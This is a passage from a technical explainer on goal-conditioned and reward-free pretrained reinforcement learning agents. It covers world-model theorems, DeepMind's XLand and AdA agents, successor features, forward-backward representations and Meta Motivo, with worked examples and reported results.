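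The model also covers only the environment's current rules. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. It might need to know this if the environment changed, so adapting to new environments takes more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

### One-step agents and single-objective agents

Richens and colleagues also proved that the result fails for agents that look only one step ahead. If every goal is a state to reach at the next step, an agent can act optimally by knowing which action is most likely to reach that state, without knowing how likely. No procedure can therefore narrow down the probabilities from the agent's choices, even if it is optimal for all such goals.

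The theorem also does not cover an agent with a single fixed objective, because such an agent has no goal input and an experimenter cannot offer it bets. In the slippery corridor, an agent whose only goal is to reach E should always step right, whether the step works 70% of the time or 20%. An experimenter therefore cannot infer the success rate from its behaviour. The agent may still have learned a model, as the Sokoban network partly did, but its competence does not prove that it has. This fits Grimm and colleagues' result that the more objectives a model must support, the less it can leave out.

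Neither result settles what the agents tested on OGBench must know. Their goals are single states to reach eventually, which have a depth of one, and the main theorem guarantees nothing at that depth. By the theorem's standard, such goals require no knowledge, because it sets no time limit and an agent moving at random in this kind of environment will eventually reach any state. OGBench does limit the time, so its agents need to know something about their mazes, but that conclusion comes from the experiments, not the theorem. Most of these environments also have continuous positions and speeds, which the proof does not cover.

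### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The first extension covers agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below 0.5. This limit matters because an agent that tossed a coin for every bet would pick the better goal half the time, which satisfies the regret bound at δ = 0.5, yet nothing could be learned from its choices.

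The second extension covers agents that can't see the full state. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals in the proof require very little of the agent. Once it has chosen a bet, it can move at random and will eventually make all the required tries, so knowledge matters only for the first choice. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without finding out that it has.

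Cifuentes acknowledges that the result depends heavily on this set-up. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent that sees the same thing everywhere could be optimal while knowing nothing about the hidden states. The result might also be false if the agent were penalized for taking too long. These are serious limits for applying it to robots or games, where time nearly always matters and the goals usually concern things the agent can see.

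A third result needs much simpler goals. In the original proof, "at most 6 times out of 10" stands for 848 sequences of successes and failures, and the agent must handle them all as one goal. Cifuentes offers only two sequences at a time: r successes in a row, with probability Pʳ, or m failures in a row, with probability (1 − P)ᵐ. Suppose an optimal agent prefers one success to four failures in a row, but prefers three failures in a row to one success. Then P must be at least (1 − P)⁴ and at most (1 − P)³, so it lies between about 0.28 and 0.32. The error also shrinks faster with depth than under the original bound. An agent's choices can therefore contain a world model even if the agent is much less general than Richens and colleagues assumed.

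### Agents that know only part of the world

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent meets the regret bound across all goals. They prove that, for any δ below 1, every imperfect agent that chooses only by the current state and the goal breaks the bound once the goals are deep enough. Small weaknesses add up over long sequences. An agent that is 99% as likely as the best one to manage some step is only 37% as likely to manage it 100 times in a row. This undercuts the idea of making the model as accurate as one likes by increasing the depth while keeping δ fixed. However, the agents in this proof have no memory of what they have already done, which is a severe handicap in a task such as counting ten tries. The agents in the original theorem do have such memory.

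Lu and colleagues instead examine one transition at a time, meaning one possible result of taking one action in one state. An agent that does well on bets about a transition must have an accurate estimate of that transition, however badly it does elsewhere. For goals of depth 100, they report a maximum error of 0.67 percentage points for transitions that pass their test, compared with 5.31 under the original theorem.

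However, the test requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to check the agent's choices against, so it can confirm that an agent understands a known part of the world but can't be used to discover an unknown part. Lu and colleagues also proved that behaviour alone can be misleading. If an agent performs badly in the real world, someone can construct a false world in which the same behaviour counts as competent, and could then mistake that world for what the agent has learned.

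In a maze with 625 states, a key and a door were placed at transitions that had passed the test, and a pen and some paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by nearly the shortest route, but often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper. The same agent could immediately achieve one new goal and fail at another of the same kind, depending on which parts of the maze it knew. This agent chose its routes by running a search algorithm on an explicit map built from its own limited experience. The experiment therefore shows that the test can find the reliable parts of a map, but not how well it would work on a network trained end to end.

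## XLand agents trained on millions of tasks

Most goal-conditioned agents accept only one kind of goal, a state to reach. XLand, a family of simulated 3D games that DeepMind introduced in 2021, instead describes goals in a small artificial language. A user can ask an agent to stay out of another player's sight, or to bring an object to either of two places. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents on millions of tasks that combined such goals with different landscapes and other players. They then tested the agents on new combinations.

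### From relations to rewards

An XLand world is a walled arena with floors at several heights, ramps and movable objects. Up to three players compete or cooperate in it. Each player sees a small colour image of the arena from its own position, and can walk, look around and carry objects. It also has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or another player for three seconds. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed.

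The goal language has four relations: holding, seeing, being near (within a metre) and being on a floor. They apply to cubes, spheres and pyramids in three colours, to floors in five colours, to the player itself and to its opponent. This makes 212 basic statements, such as "the opponent is near the purple sphere", and a goal can require any of them to be true or false. Statements joined by "and" form an option, and a goal consists of one or more options joined by "or". At each step the reward is

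r = max over options of (min over the statements in that option)

where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The minimum is 1 only if every statement in the option is true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is completely true.

Take the goal "hold the purple sphere and be near the yellow cube, or have the black pyramid on the orange floor":

| Situation | Holding sphere | Near cube | Pyramid on orange floor | Reward |
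|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent picks up the sphere, far from the cube | 1 | 0 | 0 | max(0, 0) = 0 |
| Agent carries the sphere to the cube | 1 | 1 | 0 | max(1, 0) = 1 |
| Agent drops the sphere | 0 | 1 | 0 | max(0, 0) = 0 |
| Agent puts the pyramid on the orange floor and leaves | 0 | 0 | 1 | max(0, 1) = 1 |

An agent that takes 200 steps to carry the sphere to the cube and then stays there gets a reward of 1 on each of the remaining 700 steps. It would get no extra reward for making both options true at once.

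Some familiar games need very few statements. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is to see the opponent, and the hider's is to avoid being seen. With up to three options of three statements each, the language can describe more than 10¹⁸ goals. Because the same statements recur in new combinations, an agent has a reason to learn what each one contributes. Newt had little reason to do this because its instructions were fixed.

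### How the network uses its goal

The part of the network that chooses actions receives the image, the goal and some information about what the agent is holding, but never the reward. The agent therefore has to judge from what it sees whether its goal is true yet. To help with this, the network is also trained to predict which of the goal's statements are currently true, with the simulator supplying the correct answers. Stooke and colleagues found that the trained network's activations showed whether the agent was in a rewarding state, with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%. The activations did not show whether every statement in the goal was true. The agent seems to mainly track the option it is pursuing.

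The agent's memory network summarises what the agent has seen without receiving the goal. The goal-attention module then uses the goal to pick out the relevant parts of this summary. It does the same for each option separately, and estimates how much reward the agent would get by pursuing that option alone.

These estimates should obey a simple rule. If V\* is the reward that the best possible policy would collect, then

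V\*(whole goal) ≥ V\*(any one of its options)

because whenever an option is true, so is the whole goal. Suppose that the network's estimate is 250 for the whole goal, 120 for its first option and 300 for its second. The first of these numbers must be too low if the last is right, so the module switches to the internal state for the second option. The trained agent's estimates followed the rule about 90% of the time.

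In one test, the agent could earn reward by putting a black pyramid on an orange floor or by putting it near a yellow sphere, among other options. It picked up the pyramid and looked for a way to the orange floor. When the sphere came into view after about 2.5 seconds, the agent's estimate for the sphere option jumped, and it took the pyramid there instead.

### Choosing tasks and training in generations

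Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent much. Before training on a task, the algorithm tries it ten times with the agent and ten times with a player that acts at random. It accepts the task under three conditions:

1. The agent rarely gets a high score.
2. The agent reliably beats the random player.
3. The random player does badly.

With one possible set of thresholds, the agent must beat the random player by at least 2 points in all ten episodes without ever scoring above 450, and the random player must average less than 5. Several agents train side by side with different thresholds. When one agent does better than another across the range of tasks, the algorithm replaces the weaker agent's network and thresholds with the stronger agent's, then changes some of the thresholds slightly.

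When Stooke and colleagues trained agents without this filter, the 10th-percentile score on held-out tasks, which an agent matches or beats on nine tasks in ten, fell by about 65%. Removing the competition between agents lowered the score by about 20%, and replacing the goal-attention module with a simpler design lowered it by roughly another 30%.

The filter can also keep useful tasks out of training. An agent that never earns reward on a task can't beat the random player, so it doesn't train on that task until skills learned on other tasks let it score.

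Early in training, the agent has a further problem. If its goal happens to be true, moving anything may make it false, and the agent can't see its reward to find out. Ordinary reward therefore discourages experiments. To encourage them, the first agents trained with self reward-play, which pays for any change in whether the goal is true:

reward = |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|

If the goal is to have two cubes near each other, the agent earns a reward of 1 for bringing them together, nothing while they stay together, and another 1 for separating them. Rewards beyond the next change don't count, so the agent always aims to bring about that change as soon as possible. Agents trained from scratch with the filter and self reward-play got at least some reward in 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps, while agents trained without these methods learned nothing useful.

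The full training had five generations. The first two used self reward-play and the last three used the ordinary reward. Each new generation started with fresh networks, so any loss in the old networks' ability to learn did not carry over. From the second generation on, the new networks spent their first four billion steps imitating the best agent of the previous generation as well as learning from reward. This worked better than training for longer. When Stooke and colleagues kept training the fourth generation, the fifth overtook it.

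The third generation of agents was trained on a different objective from the second. The agents still received goals in the same language, but they now earned reward for keeping a goal true instead of repeatedly achieving and undoing it. The new networks imitated their second-generation teacher only at steps that followed an unrewarded one, so they could copy how it achieved goals without copying its habit of undoing them. The third generation quickly surpassed its teacher's scores. This suggests that much of the skill was useful for both objectives, although transferring it took new networks and billions of steps.

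### Held-out tasks and sudden changes of goal

*Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that DeepMind trained its final generation of agents on about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. Each agent had 200 billion steps of experience across 3.4 million tasks, which would be roughly 845 years of play at normal speed.

The highest possible score varies from task to task and is usually unknown. Stooke and colleagues therefore divided each score by the score of the best combination of trained agents they had for the game. A normalised score of 100% means the agent matches this reference, which may be well short of perfect play.

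| Result on held-out tasks | After two generations | After five generations |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| Normalised score, 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Normalised score, median | 79% | 112% |

Almost all of the remaining 5% required the agent to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor, which even a human could not do against these opponents. In one other task, a bug had put an object out of reach. The final agents got some reward in every task that was possible. This is a lenient measure, since one rewarded step out of 900 is enough, but the high score at the 10th percentile shows that the agents usually did far more.

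It is less clear how new the goals were. The algorithm rejected any training game that matched a test game or differed from it only in the colours of the objects. But a game is a set of goals, one for each player, so the agent's own goal in a test could have appeared in training with a different goal for its opponent. This is very likely for short goals, because there are only 424 goals with a single statement (212 statements, each required to be true or false).

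In the most direct test of redirecting the agent, Stooke and colleagues used these short goals in 500 tasks where the goal changed partway through the episode, which never happened in training. For comparison, they gave the new goal to the same agent after clearing its memory, as though a new episode had begun. The scores were almost identical. The agent switched immediately, with no noticeable tendency to keep pursuing the old goal. They suggest that this may be because the memory network does not receive the goal, so what it stores remains useful when the goal changes. The other players stood still in this test, and both goals were probably familiar, so it is stronger evidence that the agent can switch between known objectives than that it can take on new ones.

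### Hand-made games

Stooke and colleagues also designed 42 tasks by hand, including some with features that training could not produce. The final agent got some reward in 36 of them, with no further training. Its average score over the whole set was 585 out of 900.

In capture the flag, the agent had to bring the opponent's cube back to its own base while its own cube was there too. The fourth-generation agent could find the opponent's cube but often got lost on the way back, while the fifth-generation agent usually returned with it. In hide and seek, the fifth-generation agent moved away from its opponent when hiding and often went up a ramp to the far side of a platform.

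Another task rewarded the agent while a sphere was off the bottom floor of a sloping arena and the agent was not holding it. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted and dropped the sphere, earning a little reward during each fall. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and tried to block it with its body, often trapping it against a wall for the rest of the episode.

Sometimes the agent seemed to succeed by trial and error. In one puzzle, a black cube and a yellow cube each had to be near a purple cube but not near each other. The solution is to line them up with the purple cube in the middle. The agent kept rearranging the cubes, reached a correct arrangement after about 50 seconds, and then stopped. It had no reward signal, so it must have recognised from the image that this arrangement was different.

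Three of the six failures involved leading or herding another player. In the simplest, the other player always followed the agent, so the agent only had to walk to the right floor and wait, but it never did. These goals resemble the impossible ones in the held-out set, and the agent probably had little or no successful practice at moving an opponent.

Two more of the failed tasks required building. The agent had used an object as a makeshift ramp in one demonstration, but it failed when it needed several ramps. It also fell into a wide gap and could not escape, a kind of trap that its training worlds never contained. In the last failed task, the agent had to search for a cube that it could see but not walk to directly. The goal language can describe all six goals, so the agent lacked the skills or experience to carry them out.

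### Thirty minutes of fine-tuning

Next, Stooke and colleagues fine-tuned the agent separately on a selection of the hand-made tasks, for 100 million steps each. They also trained new networks from scratch for the same number of steps. The table gives average scores as a share of 900, the maximum possible score.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fresh network after 100 million steps | 9% |
| XLand agent without retraining | 39% |
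| XLand agent after 100 million steps | 77% |

The fine-tuned agent improved on every task, while the fresh networks got no reward on most of them. The clearest case is the follower task, which the agent had failed completely before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it consistently led the other player to the right floor. It evidently already had most of the necessary skills, such as finding a floor and walking to it, but had not combined them this way.

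Stooke and colleagues also report an average improvement of 340%, much more than a rise from 39% to 77% would suggest. This figure is presumably an average of the percentage gains on individual tasks, in which case tasks with very low starting scores would dominate it.

Fine-tuning took 100 million steps, or about 30 minutes of computing. The last generation of the original training alone was 2,000 times longer. But the simulator runs much faster than normal speed, and at normal speed the fine-tuning would have lasted about 154 days, which is not fast by human standards.

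The fresh networks trained only for as long as the fine-tuning took, and without the filter or self reward-play, so the comparison shows only that the XLand weights were a very good starting point. Each hand-made task also used a fixed arena that always started the same way, so part of the improvement may come from learning its layout. Every task still had a goal in the XLand language, so the experiment shows that the agent can quickly learn difficult goals of a familiar kind, but not how it would cope with an objective that the language can't describe.

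### AdA: adapting within a few attempts

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team tried to make adaptation much faster. Its agent, AdA, learns a new task by remembering earlier attempts, without changing its weights.

AdA plays in XLand 2.0, which adds rules that turn some objects into others. For example, the goal might be to hold a purple cube in an arena that contains only a yellow sphere, a black cube and a black pyramid. One rule turns the sphere and the black cube into a purple cube when they come near each other. Another makes the sphere and the pyramid disappear. If both rules are hidden, no agent can reliably choose the right pair the first time.

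AdA therefore gets several trials at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The arena resets after each trial, but AdA keeps its memory. If it loses the sphere by combining it with the pyramid in the first trial, it can use the black cube in the second. Training on a vast number of such tasks, with one to six trials each, teaches the network to use its memory to learn. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning.

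AdA's memory is a transformer, a network that can access a long sequence of earlier observations. A standard recurrent network, which compresses the past into a fixed set of numbers, failed to adapt in these tasks. Unlike the 2021 agent, AdA also receives its previous reward as an input, which directly indicates whether an experiment has worked. Like MuZero, it learns to predict rewards, values and action probabilities a few steps ahead.

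As in the first XLand, most random tasks would teach AdA little. One method of choosing training tasks keeps an archive of those on which AdA seems to fall furthest short of the best possible score. This estimate uses only the last trial, because if AdA fails a task at first but then solves it, the task is already within its abilities.

The team compared AdA with trained human players on 30 hand-made tasks that were new to AdA. AdA adapted about as quickly and as well as the people did. Since the people had a lifetime's experience of handling objects and AdA had an enormous amount of practice in XLand, the comparison measures how fast each could learn one more task. AdA could also improve after watching a first-person demonstration.

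These results are a large advance on fine-tuning with 154 days' worth of play, but they mainly concern new rules. AdA still receives a description of its goal and has to work out how to achieve it, which it does well. This is a harder version of swapping the controls in the corridor. AdA might also be able to use its reward input to discover an objective that nobody has described, but a task with hidden rules and a stated goal does not test this.

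### Open versions

DeepMind's experiments needed a lot of computing power, but later projects have made smaller versions of the idea available to other researchers. XLand-MiniGrid, released in 2023, replaces the 3D arenas with simple grids but keeps changeable rules and goals. It can generate about 100 million different tasks and run more than 8,000 copies of the environment at once on a graphics processor, simulating tens of millions of steps per second.

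*XLand-100b*, a dataset from 2025, records agents learning nearly 30,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks, from their first attempts to skilled play. It contains 2.5 billion episodes and 100 billion steps. A network trained to predict the next action in these records may learn to improve over successive attempts, as AdA does, without its own trial and error during training.

Kinetix, which Matthews, Beukman and colleagues introduced in 2024, generates two-dimensional physics puzzles in which an agent controls the motors and thrusters of randomly built machines. After training on tens of millions of these puzzles, the agent could solve some hand-designed ones without retraining. Fine-tuning it on a particular puzzle worked much better than training a new agent from scratch, and solved some puzzles that new agents never did. The objective is always to make the green shape touch the blue one without touching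 a red one. Kinetix shows that training on varied bodies and surroundings can greatly improve both performance on new puzzles without retraining and the results of retraining, even when the objective never varies. This kind of variety may also explain some of XLand's success.

### Many objectives or one broad objective?

One interpretation of the XLand results is that agents trained on a wide range of tasks learn skills, such as navigating, searching and moving objects, that they can use for almost any objective. How the agents handle sudden changes of goal and how quickly they can be fine-tuned both support this interpretation.

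Another interpretation is that the agent has learned a single, broader objective, which is to make the stated goal true. Formally, this is correct, as it is for other goal-conditioned agents. From the third generation on, all the training used one reward function of the arena's state s and the goal g:

R(s, g) = 1 if g is true in s, and 0 otherwise

On this view, changing the goal is like moving the cheese in the mouse's maze. The agent behaves differently because its input has changed, while its objective stays the same. What a user can ask for then depends on what the goal language can express:

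| Objective | Can an XLand goal express it? |
|---|---|
| Keep the sphere off the orange floor | Yes |
| Stay out of the opponent's sight | Yes |
| Touch the blue floor exactly once | No, because a goal refers only to the present |
| Hold the cube for ten seconds, then put it down | No, for the same reason |
| Hold the yellow cube if possible, otherwise the purple one | No, because every true option pays the same |
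| Finish only just ahead of the opponent | No, because a goal can't refer to scores |

The language can express much more than a list of places to reach, and it covers avoidance well. But it still could not express several of the Frostbite goals, such as touching each ice floe once or narrowly beating a friend. A person controlling the agent could get around some of these limits by changing the goal at the right moment, for example by switching after ten seconds from holding the cube to not holding it, but the person would then be doing the part of the task that the agent cannot.

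The idea of one broad objective better fits the agent's behaviour without retraining. Every zero-shot success was on a goal stated in the familiar language, and the agent has no other way to receive an objective. But a network with one objective can still contain skills that retraining could use for others, and the transfer from self reward-play to ordinary reward suggests that this one does. The fine-tuning experiments don't show how far those skills extend, because they also used only goals stated in that language.

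A better experiment would fine-tune the agent on objectives from the bottom half of the table. Touching the blue floor exactly once would be a good choice, since the agent can already find and recognise floors. If the agent's skills are largely independent of its objective, it should learn this about as fast as an equally difficult goal that the language can express. If its skills depend on making a stated goal true, it should learn much more slowly, perhaps more slowly than a network trained from scratch.

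Researchers could also give an agent a goal that conflicts with its reward, such as telling it to hold the purple sphere but rewarding it only for leaving the sphere alone. An agent that had learned to make stated goals true would start by picking up the sphere, and the number of steps it needed to stop would measure how strongly its skill was tied to that objective. Researchers could run the same test on AdA without retraining it, because it observes its rewards. If AdA left the sphere alone after a trial or two, it would be using its memory to find the objective as well as the rules.

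Both experiments need a comparison agent that trains for just as long, in equally varied worlds, but with only one goal. Otherwise the benefit of varied goals could not be separated from the benefit of varied surroundings, which was large in Kinetix. Stooke and colleagues trained an agent that partly fits this description. Its single goal was to be near a yellow cube in a changing set of arenas, and they used it to produce worlds of suitable difficulty. Fine-tuning an agent like this on the hand-made tasks would show how much of the XLand agent's head start came from its 700,000 games.

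## Agents pretrained without a task reward

An XLand agent can only take on goals that can be described in its goal language, which people fixed before training. Other agents learn about their environment without a task reward, and a user can instruct them with a new reward function after training. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) strictly defines the aim as producing a near-optimal policy for a new reward without fine-tuning, planning or much computation. These agents show how well redirection can work when designers plan for it from the start, and how much skill at each task they lose as a result.

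### Predicting features instead of reward

Most of these methods build on successor features, which Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. Where an ordinary value function predicts reward, successor features predict how much of each of several features a policy will meet. Suppose that the reward for a step is a weighted sum of that step's features:

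r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … = w · φ

Here φ is the list of features and w is the list of weights. The successor features of taking action a in situation s, and following a given policy afterwards, are

ψ(s, a) = expected value of [φ at step 1 + γ × φ at step 2 + γ² × φ at step 3 + …]

where γ is the discount. The value of the action is then

Q(s, a) = w · ψ(s, a)

This works because the weights are the same at every step, so the agent gets the same result whether it applies them before or after adding up the features. The agent can learn ψ the way the corridor agent filled in its table, treating each feature in turn as the reward. When the objective changes, only the weights need to change.

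An agent might have two stored policies for Frostbite, one for fishing and one for building, and two features, fish caught and blocks added to the igloo. At the start of a game, the expected features are (8, 1) for the fishing policy and (1, 6) for the building policy.

| Weights (fish, blocks) | Fishing policy | Building policy |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 8 + 1 = 9 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 6 |
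| (−1, 0) | −8 | −1 |

The last row penalises catching fish. The building policy now scores higher than the other policy, but still below 0, which a policy that avoided fish altogether would score. The predictions are all correct, but the agent has no policy for avoiding fish because neither of its old objectives required one.

Successor features therefore describe both the environment and a particular policy. The map of the corridor records where every action leads, whatever the agent usually does, but the fishing policy's successor features record only what happens if the agent keeps fishing. The agent can use them to evaluate its old policy under a new reward immediately, but this doesn't identify the best policy for that reward.

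### Combining old policies

An agent can do better than picking one stored policy and sticking to it. In generalised policy improvement, it looks at every action in its current situation, works out the action's value under each stored policy with the new weights, and takes the action with the highest value anywhere on the list:

chosen action = the a with the largest value of w · ψᵢ(s, a) over all stored policies i

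It repeats this at every step. Barreto and colleagues proved that the resulting policy performs at least as well as every stored policy in every situation, except for a possible loss caused by prediction errors.

In one example, a corridor agent has one policy that always walks right and another that always walks left. The end cells no longer stop the episode. The agent's features record which cell it enters, and the new objective gives a reward of 1 for entering C. The table gives the higher of the two policies' values for each step.

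| Cell | Stepping left | Stepping right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.9 | right |
| B | 0.81 | 1 | right |
| D | 1 | 0.81 | left |
| E | 0.9 | 0.81 | left |

Always walking right reaches C only from A and B, and always walking left reaches it only from D and E. Combining the two policies reaches C from all four cells, although neither was trained to go there. In the Frostbite example, the method guarantees a score of at least −1. It might do better because it chooses again at every step, but it isn't guaranteed to score 0.

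Barreto and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the agent can lose compared with the best possible policy for the new reward:

loss ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) × (φₘₐₓ × distance + ε)

The distance is between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has stored an optimal policy. φₘₐₓ is the greatest length of the feature list at any step, and ε is the largest prediction error. Suppose the fishing policy is optimal for (1, 0) and the building policy for (0, 1), with γ = 0.9, φₘₐₓ = 1 and no prediction errors. For new weights of (1, 0.1), the distance is 0.1, so the agent loses at most 2. For (−1, 0), the nearest old weights are (0, 1), at a distance of about 1.41, and the limit is 28. But if the agent can catch at most one fish per step, its total under these weights is between −10 and 0, so it cannot lose more than 10 anyway. The theorem is therefore useful for objectives close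 to old ones but of little use for reversals.

In one experiment, an agent crossed four rooms containing three kinds of object, whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps over a series of 250 tasks. With successor features, the agent earned more than twice the average reward it earned with another method that reused old policies, and that method earned roughly twice as much as ordinary value learning. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm trained to reach four target positions also got better at reaching eight others. However, the researchers had made the distance to each of the 12 targets a feature, so they had effectively listed the test objectives in advance.

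### A policy for every set of weights

Comparing stored policies takes longer as their number grows. Later methods train one network that takes the reward weights as an input, now usually called the task vector z. During training, the algorithm picks many task vectors, often at random, and the network learns a policy for each one that maximises the made-up reward φ(s) · z. The network can learn these policies from recordings of an agent exploring that contain no task reward.

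To give the agent a real objective, a user takes a sample of recorded states and labels each with its new reward. Linear regression then finds the task vector that fits these labels best:

z = the vector with the smallest average of (r(s) − φ(s) · z)²

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) explain in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* that the resulting policy is optimal if the features can reproduce the reward exactly and the network has learned its task perfectly. If the features can't reproduce the reward exactly, the agent receives a somewhat different objective.

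The corridor shows how bad this can be. Suppose the agent has two features: its position, which runs from −2 at A to 2 at E, and a constant 1. Suppose also that the sample contains each cell equally often.

| Reward and features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 at E, fitted with two features | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Reward 1 at C, fitted with two features | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
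| Reward 1 at C, fitted after adding position squared | −0.09 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.34 | −0.09 |

The fitted reward for E is wrong in four of the five cells, but it still peaks at E, so the agent moves toward it. The fitted reward for C is the same in every cell, so it gives the agent no reason to go to C. Adding a third feature, the square of the position, makes the fitted reward for C peak at C, which more training with only the first two features could not have done.

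This kind of agent could take on some of the Frostbite goals that agents limited to reaching a target state could not. If points are one of its features, a weight of −1 on them rewards the lowest possible score. Getting close to 300 points without going over is harder. A policy that always scores 300 has the same expected points as one that scores 0 or 600 with equal probability, so no weight on points can favor one over the other. The agent would need a feature for finishing at or just below 300, and a person or training method would have to have included it beforehand.

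### Forward-backward representations

The choice of features matters a lot. Touati and colleagues tried ten ways of learning them, and most gave inconsistent results. The most consistent method they tested was forward-backward representation learning, which learns the features and the predictions together. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced this method.

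The method starts from an agent's future visits. If the corridor agent steps right from B and keeps going, its discounted visits are 1 to C, 0.9 to D and 0.81 to E. The value of any reward function follows by multiplication: a reward of 1 at E gives 0.81, and an additional penalty of 1 at C brings this down to −0.19. Real environments have far too many states for such a list, so two networks compress it:

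expected visits to s′ ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′)

The forward network F summarises where the policy for task vector z will go after action a. The backward network B summarises how an agent can get to state s′, and ρ(s′) is how common that state is in the data. Both networks learn from records of a state, an action and the next state, using the same kind of update as a value function. Once a user supplies a reward, the rest takes two steps:

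z = average of r(s) × B(s) over the labelled states

chosen action = the a with the largest value of F(s, a, z) · z

When the objective is to reach a single state, z is B of that state, so the objectives of an ordinary goal-conditioned agent are a special case.

Touati and Ollivier proved that an exact forward-backward representation contains an optimal policy for every reward function. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) showed in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that, for the representation to be exact, the lists of numbers that F and B produce must each be at least as long as the number of combinations of state and action. That means ten numbers for the corridor, but infinitely many for a robot with continuous positions. With shorter lists, the predicted optimal values for some rewards are wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. Researchers often use lists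 of about 50 numbers, so "all rewards" is an ideal that trained agents don't reach. MuZero's model can omit whatever its reward doesn't require. These representations also have to leave something out, but no single task determines what.

### Comparison with specialists

A behavioural foundation model is an agent that learns without a task reward and can then be given many different ones. The obvious test is to compare it with specialist agents, each trained on one of the test rewards.

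Touati and colleagues compared a forward-backward agent, pretrained without rewards, with specialist agents on 13 simulated control tasks. All the agents learned from the same recordings, but the specialists were also given the rewards. When the recordings covered the environment well, the forward-backward agent reached 85% of the specialists' performance. Because the agents shared the same recordings, the 15% gap is a fairly clean measure of how much performance the forward-backward agent lost on those tasks by not specializing.

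In a harder case, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's agent, Meta Motivo, to control a simulated human body with 69 control signals. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* reports tests of the agent on maximising 45 reward functions, taking up 50 poses and imitating 990 recorded movements it had not trained on. For comparison, the researchers trained a specialist from scratch for each reward function and pose, using TD3, a standard method for learning continuous movements.

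| Test | Meta Motivo, 25 million parameters | Meta Motivo, 288 million parameters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward over 45 reward functions | 152 | 180 | 250 |
| Poses reached | 48% | 66% | 98% |
| New movements imitated | 83% | 84% | 94% |

On average, the smaller model earned 61% of the specialist's reward on each task, and the larger one earned 72%. Meta Motivo is less skilled than the specialist, but it can take on a new reward without retraining, after about ten seconds of processing. The larger model also matched a planner that searched with the true simulator. The planner scored 179 and took at least half an hour per ten-second episode.

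The gap in reward probably overstates the gap in useful skill. Fifty people who watched clips of the smaller Meta Motivo model and the TD3 specialists judged that both carried out the reward tasks about equally often. They found Meta Motivo's movements more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3's in 4%. Some of the specialists' extra reward may have come from odd movements that the reward functions did not rule out.

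In another respect, the comparison favours Meta Motivo. It had no task reward, but it was trained with 29 hours of motion capture from real people, and its training encouraged policies that visited similar body positions. The recordings gave it a strong hint about which movements a user might want. It does worse on movements unlike the recordings, such as those on the ground, and it can't handle objects or find its way around a room.

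Pretraining takes fewer steps per task as the number of tasks grows. Meta Motivo was trained for 30 million steps in total. If each of the 45 specialists trained on rewards took as many steps, they needed 1.35 billion together. Someone who wants only one behaviour would still do better to train a specialist.

### Good policies that regression misses

Part of the gap comes from the step that turns a reward into a task vector. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* that regression fits the reward across all the sampled states, most of which usually have little reward. If only a few states have high rewards, the regression can be badly wrong about those few and still have a small average error.

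They also proved that the loss from using a fitted reward is at most

(difference in state visits) × (largest error in the fitted reward)

where the difference is between the policy that suits the fitted reward and the one that suits the true reward. The loss is zero if either factor is zero. The corridor's fitted reward for E was wrong in most cells and still did no harm, because it led to the same walk.

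The method starts from the task vector found by regression and adjusts it to widen the gap in fitted reward between high-reward states and the rest, without changing the network. On nine kinds of task from OGBench, a collection of maze and robot-arm tasks, it raised one type of pretrained agent's success rate from 31.1% to 39.1%. A goal-conditioned agent using the same kind of features reached 37.7%, even though it was trained entirely to reach goals, but it remained better at some of the robot-arm tasks.

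In one maze, regression led to 74% success for an agent with 50 features but only 9% for one with 500, while the adjusted task vectors gave 88% and 80%. The agent with 500 features evidently had good policies for the maze that regression failed to find. Adjusting the task vectors also improved performance on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks with Meta Motivo's type of features, and crawling was among the largest gains. Meta Motivo's trouble with movements on the ground may therefore be partly due to choosing the wrong task vector.

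Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, found further evidence of unused skill. They searched the task vectors of frozen agents for large collections of successful behaviours that differed from one another. The search worked well long before pretraining ended, while the agents were still getting better at following new rewards. Agents apparently acquire the varied behaviours first and take longer to learn to pick the right one for a given reward. This is the same distinction as between the information in the corridor table and the agent's use of it, except that here a better task vector is enough for the agent to show the skill.

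### Limits set by training

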